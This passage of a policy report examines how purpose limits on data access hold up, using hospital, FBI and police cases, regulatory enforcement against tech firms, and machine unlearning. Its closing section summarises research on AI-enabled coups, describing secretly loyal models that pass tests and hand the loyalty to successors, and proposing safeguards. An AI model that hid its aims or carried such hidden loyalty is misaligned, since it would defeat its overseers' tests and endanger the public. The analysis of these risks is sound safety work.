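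They also call the risk from AI "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people, which overlooks some differences that help the company. It can give an agent a temporary login for each task, such as one that opens only the conversations in a single fault report, which it can't easily do for employees. The access records can then show which agent acted, and for whom. The company can also store the agent's instructions and compare them with what the agent opened, whereas it has no such record of an engineer's reasons for opening a file. That comparison would catch an agent that strays from its task, but not an employee who gives the agent a false task.

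## Do purpose limits stop insiders who already have access?

Software that checks a declared purpose can't verify that the declaration is true, so a purpose limit on staff depends largely on whether they obey it when they could probably get away with breaking it. AI developers have published almost nothing about this. Hospitals, the FBI and police forces have had the problem for longer, because they let thousands of people open sensitive records but forbid them to do so without a work reason.

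### A warning email at a hospital

*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports the best experiment, which ran at a large academic medical centre between January and July 2018. The centre's monitoring system flagged 444 medical staff who had opened the electronic record of a patient they weren't treating, without permission. The centre chose 219 of them at random and emailed them the night they were flagged, telling them that they had opened a record with no known work purpose and that this violated the patient's privacy. The other 225 got no email. The centre disciplined nobody until the trial was over, because punishments would have spoiled the comparison.

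Four of the 219 warned staff (2 per cent) opened records improperly again by the end of July, compared with 90 of the 225 who got no email (40 per cent). The unwarned group did so another 326 times, 313 of them to view the same patient's records as before. So most of the repeat offenders were interested in one particular person rather than browsing, and they kept looking because nobody told them to stop.

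That is a huge effect for one email, and the paper has flaws. It calls itself a nonrandomized trial but describes a random choice. Its methods section mentions a statistical test on hospitals' Medicaid costs, which seems to be left over from a different study. Culbertson works for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records. Still, only an enormous bias would produce a gap between 2 and 40 per cent, and the centre later confirmed that every flagged visit was a real breach.

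The more important limit is that the trial measured only second offences by people the system had already caught. It can't show how many staff the system missed, or how many never looked because they knew about the monitoring. The email also both reminded people of the rule and revealed that somebody was watching. The watching probably mattered more, because medical staff know that they shouldn't read a neighbour's file. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy* supports this with a survey of 303 employees at a Taiwanese medical centre, in which staff who thought punishment more certain were more likely to say they would follow the privacy rules. But stated intentions are much weaker evidence than the behaviour of the 444 people in the trial.

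The hospital could check access without asking anyone for a purpose. It knew who was treating each patient, so it could search the access records for people who had opened the file of a patient they weren't treating. An AI developer can run a similar check on user logs if it links each conversation to a fault report or an abuse flag, but the check doesn't work for a researcher who has permission to read whatever looks interesting.

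### The FBI's searches of Americans' messages

The FBI's rule for searching Section 702 data is much closer to a pure purpose limit. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without an individual court order. Messages from Americans who write to those foreigners are collected too. FBI staff may search the data for an American's name, phone number or email address, but in general only to find foreign intelligence. They also need specific facts that make the search likely to succeed, and the search must be no broader than necessary. An agent who is authorized to use the data still breaks the rule by looking up an American out of curiosity.

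Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division audit these searches. For several years they found little wrong, but from about 2016 they found more and more improper searches. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) lists some of the worst. FBI staff searched for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Some of these searches were "batch jobs", in which one person runs a long list of names under a single justification, so one bad decision could produce thousands of improper searches. In 2018 the special court that supervises the programme found that the FBI's practice violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches.

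The FBI then tightened its rules several times. The table shows how many searches used an American's details, based on the Inspector General's review and the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026) from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies.

| Year to November | Searches on Americans | Main rules introduced |
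|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | Staff already had to give a reason, usually from a menu (since 2019) |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Section 702 data left out of searches by default; lawyers approve large batches; staff write their own reason |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Advance approval for searches on politicians, journalists and religious groups |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Reason required before the search runs; penalties for repeated carelessness |
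| 2024 | 5,518 | Advance approval for nearly every search on an American; Justice Department audits all of them |
| 2025 | 7,413 | The 2024 rules continue |

The early totals overstate how many Americans the FBI looked up. One investigation into foreign hackers accounted for most of the jump in 2021, and if a batch of searches includes a single American, the FBI counts every search in the batch as a search on an American.

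The share of improper searches fell as well. Justice Department lawyers found that about 9.4 per cent of the searches they reviewed broke the purpose standard in 2021 and 3.1 per cent in 2022. In the year after a new law took effect in April 2024, the figure was below 1 per cent. HSToday carried an announcement from the FBI's own auditors that 96 per cent of searches complied after the reforms of 2021 and 2022, "a 14% improvement" on the audit before the reforms. If that means percentage points, nearly one search in five had broken the rules before the reforms, about twice the lawyers' figure for 2021. The lawyers and the auditors probably didn't count quite the same things, but both found a large fall.

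After April 2024 the lawyers reviewed every search that staff had labelled as being about an American. They checked about 9,089 in the following year and found 127 that broke a rule. Of these, 68 failed the purpose standard. The user had misspelled a search term in 37 cases, searched more broadly than they should have in 13, and lacked enough facts to justify the search in 18, or about one in 500 of the searches reviewed. Most of the other violations were searches made without the required approval, and nearly half of those happened in the first two months of the new rule. A later government fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), puts overall compliance at 98.9 per cent.

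### Why the FBI improved

The largest fall in searches came soon after the FBI changed a default setting, which had little to do with anybody's motives. Until 2021, staff who searched several FBI databases at once also searched the Section 702 data unless they excluded it, and many didn't know they were searching it. In June and August of that year, the FBI reversed the default so that staff had to choose to include the data. The court later noted a "precipitous decline" in searches on Americans and could find no other apparent explanation.

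Much of the FBI's misuse was therefore accidental, and a better default setting removed it. AI developers could make a similar change with little effort. An internal search tool that leaves out user conversations unless an engineer asks for them would prevent a lot of unnecessary reading of them.

Requiring staff to write reasons for their searches also seems to have helped. At first the FBI let staff pick a reason from a menu, and the court doubted that these choices were informative. Staff then had to type out the facts behind each search. The Inspector General thinks this made people consider the rule before searching, and it also gave auditors facts to check. But the Inspector General didn't try to measure how much each reform contributed, because the FBI introduced so many within a few years.

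There is less evidence on deliberate misuse. Some staff found ways to read search results without entering a reason, until the FBI began requiring the reason first. One employee labelled an American as a foreigner to avoid writing a justification. Between June 2023 and November 2024 the FBI ruled on more than 800 cases and found negligence in six. It referred one employee for investigation of suspected intentional or reckless misconduct.

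The audits can't establish that very few FBI staff abuse the system on purpose, though that may be true. A reviewer checks whether the written facts support the search, so an agent who invented plausible facts about an ex-partner might well pass. The Inspector General relied on the department lawyers' judgements and didn't re-examine individual searches.

The auditors also did not see every search. They reviewed only samples of the searches that staff labelled as foreign, and in one set of 10,667 they found 64 that were about Americans. A filter in the FBI's main search system had also been running searches that nobody recorded. Department lawyers noticed it in about August 2024, and the FBI switched it off in early 2025. Without records, nobody could tell how many of those searches were improper. Other parts of the FBI have a similar weakness. GAO (2026), Congress's audit office, found that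 the bureau relies on staff to report their own violations of its rules on assessments, a type of preliminary inquiry. The FBI accepts that this probably undercounts violations.

Under the stricter rules, searches on Americans fell by more than 99 per cent between 2021 and 2024. Some of the lost searches were improper or accidental, but several officials told the Inspector General they feared staff were now skipping searches they ought to run and might miss a threat. Staff had to fill in a long form, wait for a lawyer and expect an audit, often for a search that would find nothing. Some called the consequences of a mistake "FISA jail". Nobody has studied how much of the fall was due to excessive caution, though ODNI mentions "individual caution" among the reasons the 2025 total remained low.

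A developer could have the same trouble with the staff who investigate abuse. If opening a flagged conversation requires a form and a lawyer's approval, an investigator with forty flags to review will open fewer of them and may miss a serious one. The developer would need an easier route for urgent cases, as the FBI has for threats to life.

The FBI's improvement may not last, either. The 2024 law required the Justice Department to audit every search on an American only until April 2026 at the latest, though the Inspector General urged the department to continue the audits. Section 702 itself lapsed on 12 June 2026. Collection continues under a one-year certification that the court approved in March, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), and Congress is arguing about renewal. Advocacy groups want the FBI to get a warrant before it searches for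 an American, which would mean that a judge, rather than an FBI lawyer, assessed the purpose of the search. Goitein (2026), in *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Explained*, argues that the law has allowed the government to spy on Americans and that reform is overdue.

### Police databases

Police officers can look up addresses, criminal records and vehicle registrations, usually with far less checking than the FBI now applies to Section 702. Van Buren, the officer in Georgia who searched licence-plate records for a private purpose, was one of many who misused this access. In 2016 the Associated Press asked state agencies and large police departments across the United States for their disciplinary records. *Across US, police officers abuse confidential databases* found that between 2013 and 2015, employees who had misused databases lost their jobs, resigned or were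 suspended more than 325 times. In more than 250 other cases they received a reprimand, counselling or another lesser penalty. They had looked up romantic partners, neighbours, business associates and journalists.

These numbers are a minimum, and nobody can calculate a rate of misuse from them. Hundreds of cases in three years is very few for the number of searches American police run, but departments discipline only the people they catch, and many don't look very hard for misuse.

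The police cases still show that a written rule and the threat of dismissal don't stop everyone. They also show that police, like hospital staff, often look up people they know.

### What is known at AI developers

On or about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Prosecutors charged an engineer who had worked at the company since July 2025 with intercepting conversations or trying to. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that officials believe the aim was to record sensitive discussions about the company's technology. The engineer pleaded not guilty, according to RIA Novosti's *Подозреваемый в прослушке офиса OpenAI в США не признает себя виновным* (2026), which cites CNBC.

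Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) reports prosecutors' allegation that the engineer had no authority to enter the room. Prosecutors also allege that the engineer had earlier used an AI tool for staff to ask about building addresses, executives' travel plans, and meeting rooms, including their capacities and calendars. The complaint cites prompts to a chatbot about building a recording device.

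If the allegations are true, the engineer broke an access rule by entering the room, but most of the questions to the staff tool would have looked normal one by one. Employees often ask where a meeting is and how many people fit in the room. Only the sequence of questions, or the recorder, would have revealed the purpose. OpenAI's staff found the recorder, and the prosecution is now using the questions as evidence. This is an important use of access records, but it comes after the event.

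The case tells us little about the security of model weights. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed them, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). Former employees told Reuters that internal code and documents at OpenAI were widely visible to staff. Their accounts may be out of date, and a research company has good reasons to let its people read each other's work. But if they are right, any limit on how staff use that material depends mostly on trust. OpenAI's statement about the weights doesn't show otherwise, because a company can guard its weights closely and still leave its code and documents open to most of its staff.

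No frontier developer publishes the numbers that would show how well its staff behave. These would include how many employees can open user conversations or weights, how often they do, what share of those visits anyone reviews, how many turn out to be improper, and what happens to the people responsible. The public can read how often FBI staff search for Americans and how many of those searches broke the rules, even though the FBI is secretive and works with classified data. Some developers could produce similar figures without much effort. Anthropic, for example, already keeps an unalterable record of each time a reviewer opens a stored business conversation on its strongest models.

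### How many misuses would a reviewer catch?

Without such figures, a simple calculation gives some idea of what a developer could expect from reviewing its access records. Suppose it reviews a share *p* of all accesses, chosen at random, and the reviewer recognises every misuse that comes up. The chance of missing one misuse is 1 − *p*. The chance of missing all of *n* misuses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of catching at least one is

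1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Share of accesses reviewed | 1 misuse | 10 misuses | 50 misuses | 300 misuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 95% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99% | over 99.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the developer checks one access in a hundred, it has about a 40 per cent chance of catching an employee who reads an acquaintance's conversations once a week for a year, but a 1 per cent chance of catching somebody who copies the weights once.

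These figures are optimistic, because reviewers don't recognise every misuse they see. If they spot only one in five, the 39 per cent falls to under 10 per cent. In Ring's case, the first supervisor saw nothing odd about an engineer who had viewed thousands of recordings. The calculation also assumes that the employee can't tell which accesses the company will review and can't use a route that nobody records. The FBI's filter was such a route for a while.

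But a sensible company would not choose which accesses to check purely at random. The unwarned hospital staff opened records improperly about two and a half times each on average, so a random 1 per cent check would have caught roughly one in forty of them. The hospital caught them because its software checked every access for a link between the employee and the patient. A developer could likewise flag every conversation that an employee opened without a matching fault report, and have people review only those.

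### Prying and theft

Monitoring works much better against prying than against theft. People who pry often come back, so the company has several chances to catch them and stop them from doing it again. Most of them also have a good job they want to keep, which is probably one reason an email worked so well at the hospital.

A thief may need to steal model weights only once, and the developer can't recall the copy. The thief may already have accepted a job with a rival or a foreign government, or may be acting under a threat to their family, and an email about policy won't do much to stop someone in either position. The Justice Department's lawyers begin reviewing each week's FBI searches the following week and have up to 180 days to finish. A review on that schedule is fast enough to stop an agent who keeps looking up a neighbour, but a stolen model could be running on another continent within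 days.

The developer therefore has to check the purpose of every request for access to the weights before granting it, which is feasible only if there are few requests. RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights, which would make this fairly easy. The FBI's lawyers managed to approve thousands of searches a year, though some staff complained about the burden.

A limit on how much data can leave the servers also helps, because it makes a thief act many times. A model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 1,500 gigabytes in compressed form. If a thief had to remove it one gigabyte at a time, a random 1 per cent review would almost certainly examine at least one of the transfers. The reviewer would still have to recognise it as theft, and each transfer might look like a researcher's ordinary work. If the reviewer recognised only one in a hundred of the transfers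 examined, the overall chance of catching the thief would be about 14 per cent. So the limit does more than the review, because it makes the theft very slow.

Misuse of the running model falls somewhere between the two. An employee who uses an unreleased model to write malware will probably send many requests, which gives a reviewer many chances to notice. But if the company employs people to test whether its models can write malware, such requests are common and mostly legitimate. To make the comparison that worked at the hospital, the company would need to keep an up-to-date list of who is testing what.

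### From patients and surveillance to chat logs

The hospital result probably carries over well to user logs. The temptation is similar, since a chat log can be as revealing as a medical record, and employees have friends, rivals and ex-partners who use chatbots. The effect would probably be smaller, though still large, because software engineers know more than nurses about how to avoid monitoring. The comparison is weaker for staff whose job is to read many users' logs, since they have no equivalent of a patient list.

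The FBI's results apply less directly to AI developers. A statute binds FBI staff, a court reviews the bureau's procedures, and auditors from another part of the Justice Department check its searches. The Inspector General credits oversight with uncovering the violations. The FBI's internal audit office, by contrast, had more than a dozen vacancies and lost its director's post in a reorganisation. A developer that relies on its own auditors has only this weaker kind of oversight, and those auditors are badly placed to object if management orders the misuse.

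The Justice Department reviewed about 25 searches on Americans a day. A developer's AI agents might run that many in a few seconds when reading logs to find faults, so software would have to do most of the reviewing and pass unusual cases to people.

A developer could repeat the hospital trial with its own staff. It would flag every conversation that an employee opened without a matching reason, warn a random half of those employees, and publish how many in each half did it again. The trial would cost very little, but the company might be reluctant to publish the figure for the unwarned half.

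## What happens when a regulator finds that a purpose limit was broken?

The regulator first has to learn of the breach, which is hard because a secondary use usually leaves no trace outside the company. If a developer trains a model on old support chats, its customers notice no loss, and the developer holds the records that could reveal the training. Cases tend to start with a complaint, a leak or an announcement by the company itself.

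In October 2019 Twitter announced that it had "inadvertently" targeted advertisements using phone numbers and email addresses that people gave it to secure their accounts, CNN's *Twitter used phone numbers gathered for account security to sell ads* (2019) reported. DW's *Twitter security phone numbers used for targeted ads* (2019) quoted the company as saying it had "recently discovered" the problem. The practice had been going on for about five years. Three months earlier the FTC had fined Facebook $5 billion for many offences, including a similar one, so Twitter may well have looked for the problem because of the Facebook case.

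Italy's regulator, the Garante, opened its case against OpenAI on its own initiative after press reports of a ChatGPT bug in March 2023, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). The bug had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations. The investigators then asked what legal basis OpenAI had for training on personal data, although the bug had nothing to do with training.

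Misuse of data in training is harder to notice than misuse in advertising. A Twitter user who saw an ad from a shop that had only their phone number could suspect that Twitter had used the number to target ads, but a model trained on two million chats will hardly ever repeat one of them to the person who wrote it.

### Twitter's security numbers

Twitter began asking people for a phone number or email address in 2013 to help them reset passwords, unlock accounts and use two-factor authentication. According to the FTC, more than 140 million people gave one for security between 2014 and 2019. Twitter didn't tell them that advertisers could match these details against their own lists or lists from data brokers, so that a shop that knew a customer's number could find that customer on Twitter.

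In May 2022 Twitter agreed to pay $150 million in a settlement that also banned it from profiting from the data. Twitter had to notify the users, offer ways of logging in that don't need a phone number, limit employees' access to personal data, and review the privacy risks of new products.

This is about as clear a purpose case as regulators get, since Twitter named one purpose and used the data for another. But the law the FTC applied was narrower than the GDPR's purpose limit. The FTC accused Twitter of deceiving its users, so it would have lost most of its case if the sign-up screen had mentioned advertising. American law punishes companies for departing from the purposes they state, which gives them a good reason to state broad ones.

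The FTC could fine Twitter only because the company was already under a 2011 order that banned it from misrepresenting its privacy practices. The agency can't fine a company for a first violation, as Bloomberg Law's *Twitter Agrees to Pay $150 Million to Settle FTC Data Probe* (2022) explains. The penalty came to a little over a dollar per person affected for about five years of use, and Twitter may well have earned more than that from better targeting.

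### Italy's fine on OpenAI

The Garante temporarily banned ChatGPT from processing Italians' data on 30 March 2023, and the service returned about four weeks later. In November 2024 the regulator fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. It found that OpenAI had not identified a legal basis before it started training on personal data, had an inadequate privacy notice and didn't check users' ages. It also found that OpenAI had failed to report a bug in March 2023 and to run an earlier campaign the Garante had ordered.

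Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, fined OpenAI in what Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) called the first fine on generative AI under the GDPR. The case wasn't really about purpose limitation, since the Garante's main complaint about training was the missing legal basis, and the breaches it listed didn't include the purpose limit in Article 5(1)(b).

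The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. The court needed only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, which was that the Garante had no authority to decide the case.

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a main office in the EU answers for its cross-border processing mainly to the regulator of that country. A company without one can face every national regulator at once, as OpenAI could when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. On 15 February 2024, three weeks after Italy's regulator, the Garante, opened formal proceedings, the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its establishment in the EU. The Garante sent Ireland the matters it considered ongoing and kept the breaches it considered finished.

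The court found no legal basis for splitting the case this way. It relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which a pending case moves to the new lead regulator if the company establishes itself in the EU before a final decision. The Garante issued its decision about nine months too late. The court also thought that a regulator's authority shouldn't depend on whether a breach was over, because judges would then have to examine the merits of a case to decide who had authority over it. Other national regulators had already passed their OpenAI files to Ireland.

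A fixed cut-off date is easy to apply, but it can leave no regulator in charge. Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, argue that the court explained why Italy lost authority but not how Ireland could gain it over conduct that ended before OpenAI's Irish office existed. Their best example is the unreported bug. OpenAI's 72-hour deadline for reporting it passed before the company incorporated its Irish subsidiary (PPC Land, 2026).

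Christakis and Monga apply the ruling to DeepSeek, which has no establishment in the EU and is under investigation by about a dozen European regulators. They argue that if DeepSeek opened an office there and had it recognised a month before one of those regulators imposed a fine, that fine and all the pending cases would fall. The law firm Advant Nctm is less concerned in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). It expects the Irish regulator to take up the merits, so that the file "merely changes hands". That seems likely for training that continued after February 2024, but Christakis and Monga have the better argument about what happened at launch.

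The Garante could appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court. Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026), a timeline of the case, listed no appeal as of late November 2026.

Another Italian case failed for a similar reason. Telepass, an electronic toll company, offered car-insurance quotes in its app and passed users' data to partner insurers without telling them. The competition authority fined it €2 million, but the Council of State annulled the fine because the authority had never consulted the Garante, the privacy regulator. *Sezioni Unite della Cassazione* (Sarzana, 2026) reports that the Court of Cassation agreed in late June 2026. The competition authority must now consult the Garante whenever a case depends on personal data, and can go ahead alone only if the Garante doesn't object or doesn't answer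 in time. The courts did not find that the company had behaved lawfully in either case.

### When the data is already inside the model

If a European regulator wins such a case against the developer that trained a general-purpose model on its support chats, it can impose a fine, but that doesn't remove the chats from the model. The EDPB lists stronger measures in its 2024 opinion on AI models. A regulator can temporarily limit the processing or order the developer to erase the unlawfully used part of its dataset. If that isn't possible, it can order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both.

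Any measure the regulator imposes has to be proportionate. Regulators may consider the risk to the people concerned, how serious the breach was, how much personal data it involved, whether the remedy is technically and financially feasible, and whether the developer could fix the problem by retraining the model. A developer that has spent more on a model therefore has a stronger argument against deleting it.

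The EDPB then considers what an unlawful start means for later use of the model, in three scenarios:

1. *The same developer runs a model that still contains the personal data.* If the regulator orders the developer to delete the data, the developer can't keep using them by running the model. Without such an order, the regulator has to judge case by case whether training and running the model are separate purposes and how far the first breach affects the second. If the developer relies on legitimate interest to run the model, its unlawful training counts against it.
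2. *Another company runs a model that still contains the data.* That company has its own duty to check that the developer didn't train the model unlawfully. A bank installing the model should ask where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach, and the riskier its use, the more closely it should look. If the model comes with filters that the bank can't remove, that counts in the bank's favour.
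3. *The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone runs it.* The GDPR doesn't apply to running such a model, so the earlier breach doesn't make its use unlawful. The regulator can still punish the developer for the training.

The second scenario could be the most effective in practice, because a published finding against a model gives customers a reason to avoid it. An annulled finding doesn't have the same effect, so the loss of the Italian decision matters beyond the €15 million fine.

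The third is generous to developers. A company can train on chats it had no right to use, make sure the model doesn't memorise them, pay a fine and keep a better model. That does little to deter secondary use. The opinion also deals only with training that lacked a legal basis, so a regulator that finds a violation of the purpose limit itself has to reason by analogy. National law may be stricter. The EDPB points to a provision of Italy's data protection code that bars the use of data processed in breach of the rules.

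### American model deletion orders

The FTC has gone further than European regulators on this point. Since 2019 it has required several companies to destroy models or algorithms as well as data, whether or not the models contained personal data. The idea is that a company shouldn't keep what it gained by breaking the rules.

| Year | Company | What the FTC accused it of | What it had to destroy |
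|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Cambridge Analytica | Collecting Facebook data deceptively through a quiz app, to profile voters | The data and any algorithms or equations that came from them |
| 2021 | Everalbum | Training facial recognition for business customers on photos from its storage app | Photos from closed accounts, and the facial-recognition models built with users' photos |
| 2022 | WW and Kurbo | Collecting children's data through a weight-loss app without proper parental consent | The data and any algorithms built with them |
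| 2023 | Edmodo | Using schoolchildren's data for advertising | Models built with children's data it had no valid consent for |
| 2023 | Ring | Using customers' videos without consent | Models and algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully |
| 2023 | Rite Aid | Running facial recognition that wrongly marked shoppers as thieves | The images and any algorithms derived from them |
| 2024 | Avast | Selling browsing data that its privacy software had collected | The browsing data it had transferred, and products and algorithms derived from them |

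The FTC developed this remedy in cases where it often couldn't impose a fine. Everalbum paid nothing, and losing its models was the main penalty. Its case is also the closest of these to the support-chat example, because people had uploaded their photos for storage and the company used them to build a product for somebody else. Rite Aid's case was mostly about a faulty system that harmed customers, and the FTC banned the company for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance.

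The orders set a limited precedent. Cambridge Analytica was already bankrupt and didn't contest its case, and the other companies settled, so the FTC never had to prove in court that it could force an unwilling company to destroy a valuable model. The models were also fairly narrow, so a company could rebuild one from lawful data without starting from nothing.

### Why a frontier model is different

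Some of these orders cover anything a company developed "in whole or in part" from the unlawful data. Taken literally, such an order would require a frontier developer to destroy its main model if it had unlawfully trained the model on one customer's chat. The developer's lawyers know that no regulator is likely to ask for that.

A more measured order would require the developer to remove only the chats, but the only sure way to remove one source from trained weights is to retrain the model without it. This is a minor inconvenience for a small billing model, but for a frontier model it would take months and a large share of the developer's computing power.

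It can also be hard to delete every copy of a model. If the developer published the weights, an order to delete them binds the developer but not the thousands of people who downloaded them. Customers may have private copies, and the developer may have trained other models on the first one's answers. The FTC told Rite Aid to pass its deletion instructions on to third parties, which works if the company knows who those third parties are.

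For a frontier model, a better order might make the developer delete the chats at once, keep them out of every later model, and retire the existing model by a fixed date rather than immediately. Frontier developers replace their models often enough that this wouldn't cost them much. The order would have to cover the base model as well as the named product, since a developer can build several generations of a product on the same base, as Moonshot did with K3 and K3.1 Pro. The company would still profit from the breach in the months before the model was retired, so the regulator would also need to fine it.

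Machine unlearning, which tries to remove the effect of particular data from a finished model without retraining it from scratch, would solve much of this if it worked reliably. Some methods split the training data into parts and retrain only for the part that held the unwanted record, but they need planning from the start and are hard to use for a single very large model. Most research on language models instead adjusts the finished weights until the model stops producing the unwanted material. This takes far less computation, but a model that no longer repeats a chat may still retain it. In the experiment by Shilov and colleagues, further training brought back the supposedly erased biology. Regulators also have no agreed test for whether unlearning has succeeded, because the real comparison is with a model that never saw the data, and nobody has trained one. As of 2026, unlearning is therefore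 more useful for stopping a model from repeating a particular person's details than for undoing unlawful training. The EDPB similarly suggests that developers assess it when somebody reports that a model has repeated their data.

### How often regulators punish anyone

Only 1.3 per cent of GDPR cases across the European Economic Area between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine, according to EDPB data cited by PPC Land (2026). In 2025 Portugal's regulator opened 3,201 cases, carried out 244 inspections and issued two fines totalling €47,000.

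Courts often annul large fines, and others go unpaid for years. PPC Land reports that regulators have announced €7.1 billion in fines since 2018, of which about €2.8 billion has been annulled or is being contested. In the same week as the Rome ruling, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon for targeted advertising. It largely agreed that Amazon had broken the rules, but found that the regulator hadn't properly assessed whether the company was at fault. Noyb said in September 2025 that Ireland had collected only 0.6 per cent of the fines it had imposed on big companies.

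A contested fine may still stand, and noyb's percentage partly reflects how long appeals take. Many of the cases behind the 1.3 per cent were probably small complaints that never called for a fine. Some end by agreement. For example, a complaint about OpenAI began with the Dutch regulator, and the Irish one recorded it as resolved and withdrawn in May 2025 (Data Protection Commission, *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022*, 2025). An agreement may satisfy the person who complained, but it doesn't establish whether the company broke the law.

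Delay is harder to excuse, because a developer can train and retire several generations of models while a complaint goes unresolved. Noyb complained about Meta's handling of sensitive data on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect. In January 2025 the EU's General Court ruled against the Irish regulator for refusing to investigate part of that complaint. In 2021 the EDPB made the Irish regulator raise its fine against WhatsApp, which ended up at €225 million, after eleven other national regulators objected to the draft decision.

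Regulators blame procedure and resources. Portugal's regulator says its process for penalties still runs on paper, with companies submitting physical originals and duplicates, and that it doesn't have enough legal specialists. It sent parliament a draft law to change the process in September 2025. Ireland's regulator is responsible for most of the large American technology companies because their European headquarters are there, so a backlog in Dublin affects the whole EU.

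Regulators' better defence is that they have changed companies' behaviour without fining them. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the lack of final decisions as regrettable but gives several examples of such changes. Within weeks of Italy's temporary ban in 2023, OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people opt out of training and introduced an age check. In June 2024 Meta agreed to pause its plan to train on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. It resumed nearly a year later with clearer notices, an easier way to object, and measures to remove identifying details and filter the model's answers.

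In August 2024 the Irish regulator asked the High Court in Dublin for an urgent order to stop X using Europeans' public posts to train the Grok chatbot. X agreed to stop for good, and the case ended the next month. But the regulator later announced an inquiry into whether X had lawfully used such posts to train Grok, according to Quinn, in *Irish Watchdog Probes X Over AI ‘Data Grab’*.

These interventions did more for users than the Italian fine, largely because they came early. Meta hadn't begun the training it paused, so it could still change which posts it used and how. Regulators can intervene this early only if they hear about the plan in time. They heard about Meta's, but they are unlikely to hear about a developer quietly reusing its support chats.

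## Who can stop a developer from misusing its own models and data?

Regulators seldom learn of an undisclosed secondary use in time to stop it, so most purpose limits depend on the company that wrote them, and that company can change them. Anthropic announced new terms that let it train on consumer chats, and Meta announced that it would use conversations with its assistant for advertising. A company has much less need to announce a change in who may use an unreleased model, or for what purpose.

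A company's leaders also control the safeguards against misuse by everyone else. Suppose a chief executive wants to find out which employee has been talking to a journalist, and asks the security team to read the journalist's conversations with the company's chatbot. The security team has permission to open conversations and is also responsible for detecting improper access. An engineer who read the conversations on their own initiative would risk dismissal, but here the order comes from the chief executive, who has the power to dismiss staff.

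### From company insider to coup

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that the leaders of AI companies, like heads of state and military officials, could use advanced AI to seize power over a country, even an established democracy. Until now, anyone who tried needed many soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and any of them could refuse or warn somebody. If AI systems better than the best human experts did this work, a leader would have far fewer people to persuade.

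A chief executive could tell the AI systems that do the company's research to make the next model secretly loyal to the executive. That model could help build its successor and pass the loyalty on, until some later model controlled military equipment. A secretly loyal model would behave well in tests, and if AI had already replaced most of the research staff, perhaps no other human would know. Researchers have trained models that hide their aims until they can act on them, so the idea has some experimental basis.

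Another route is to keep the strongest model within a small circle, citing security, and use it for strategy, persuasion or hacking. Davidson and colleagues estimate how much labour this would give the circle. They start from a forecast that by 2030 the largest AI company will have computing power equal to 100 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, each performing about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and busy 40 per cent of the time:

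10⁸ × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 10²³ operations a second.

Estimates of the human brain's computation range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. If AI used computing power as efficiently as the brain does, the company could run between one million copies (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and ten billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³). That range is too wide for a useful forecast, but even a million tireless experts would far outnumber any AI company's staff.

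### Rules for using models inside the company

Several of the remedies Davidson and colleagues propose would limit the purposes for which an institution can use AI internally. One is to train AI systems to follow only orders that match the official purposes of the institution using them. In a company, for example, a model should refuse to help executives undermine the board's oversight of them. The company should also log how staff use its models and have reviewers compare the logs with each person's duties, much as the hospital compared its access records with its list of who was treating whom.

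A model might need sign-off from several people before helping with research that could be either legitimate or dangerous, and from more people if the project uses a lot of computing power. Staff should have access to models without safeguards only through interfaces that record what they do, or with permission from several people. Alternatively, the company could create such a model only for a particular test and delete it afterwards.

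Davidson and colleagues also want to divide the work of building a model. One team would write the document that sets out how the model should behave, another would turn it into training data, and a third would run the training, so that nobody could plant a loyalty in the model without help. As soon as training ended, the company would take a digital fingerprint of the weights and store the fingerprint in several safe places. If the weights later stopped matching it, someone had altered the model. A matching fingerprint wouldn't show that the training was honest, so they also want independent auditors to search models for hidden objectives.

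These safeguards have to withstand the company's most senior people, who are considered the most significant threat. Anthropic's 2025 security standard was far lower, as it did not require protection even against ordinary engineers who could request access to the systems that process its weights.

### Would the rules hold?

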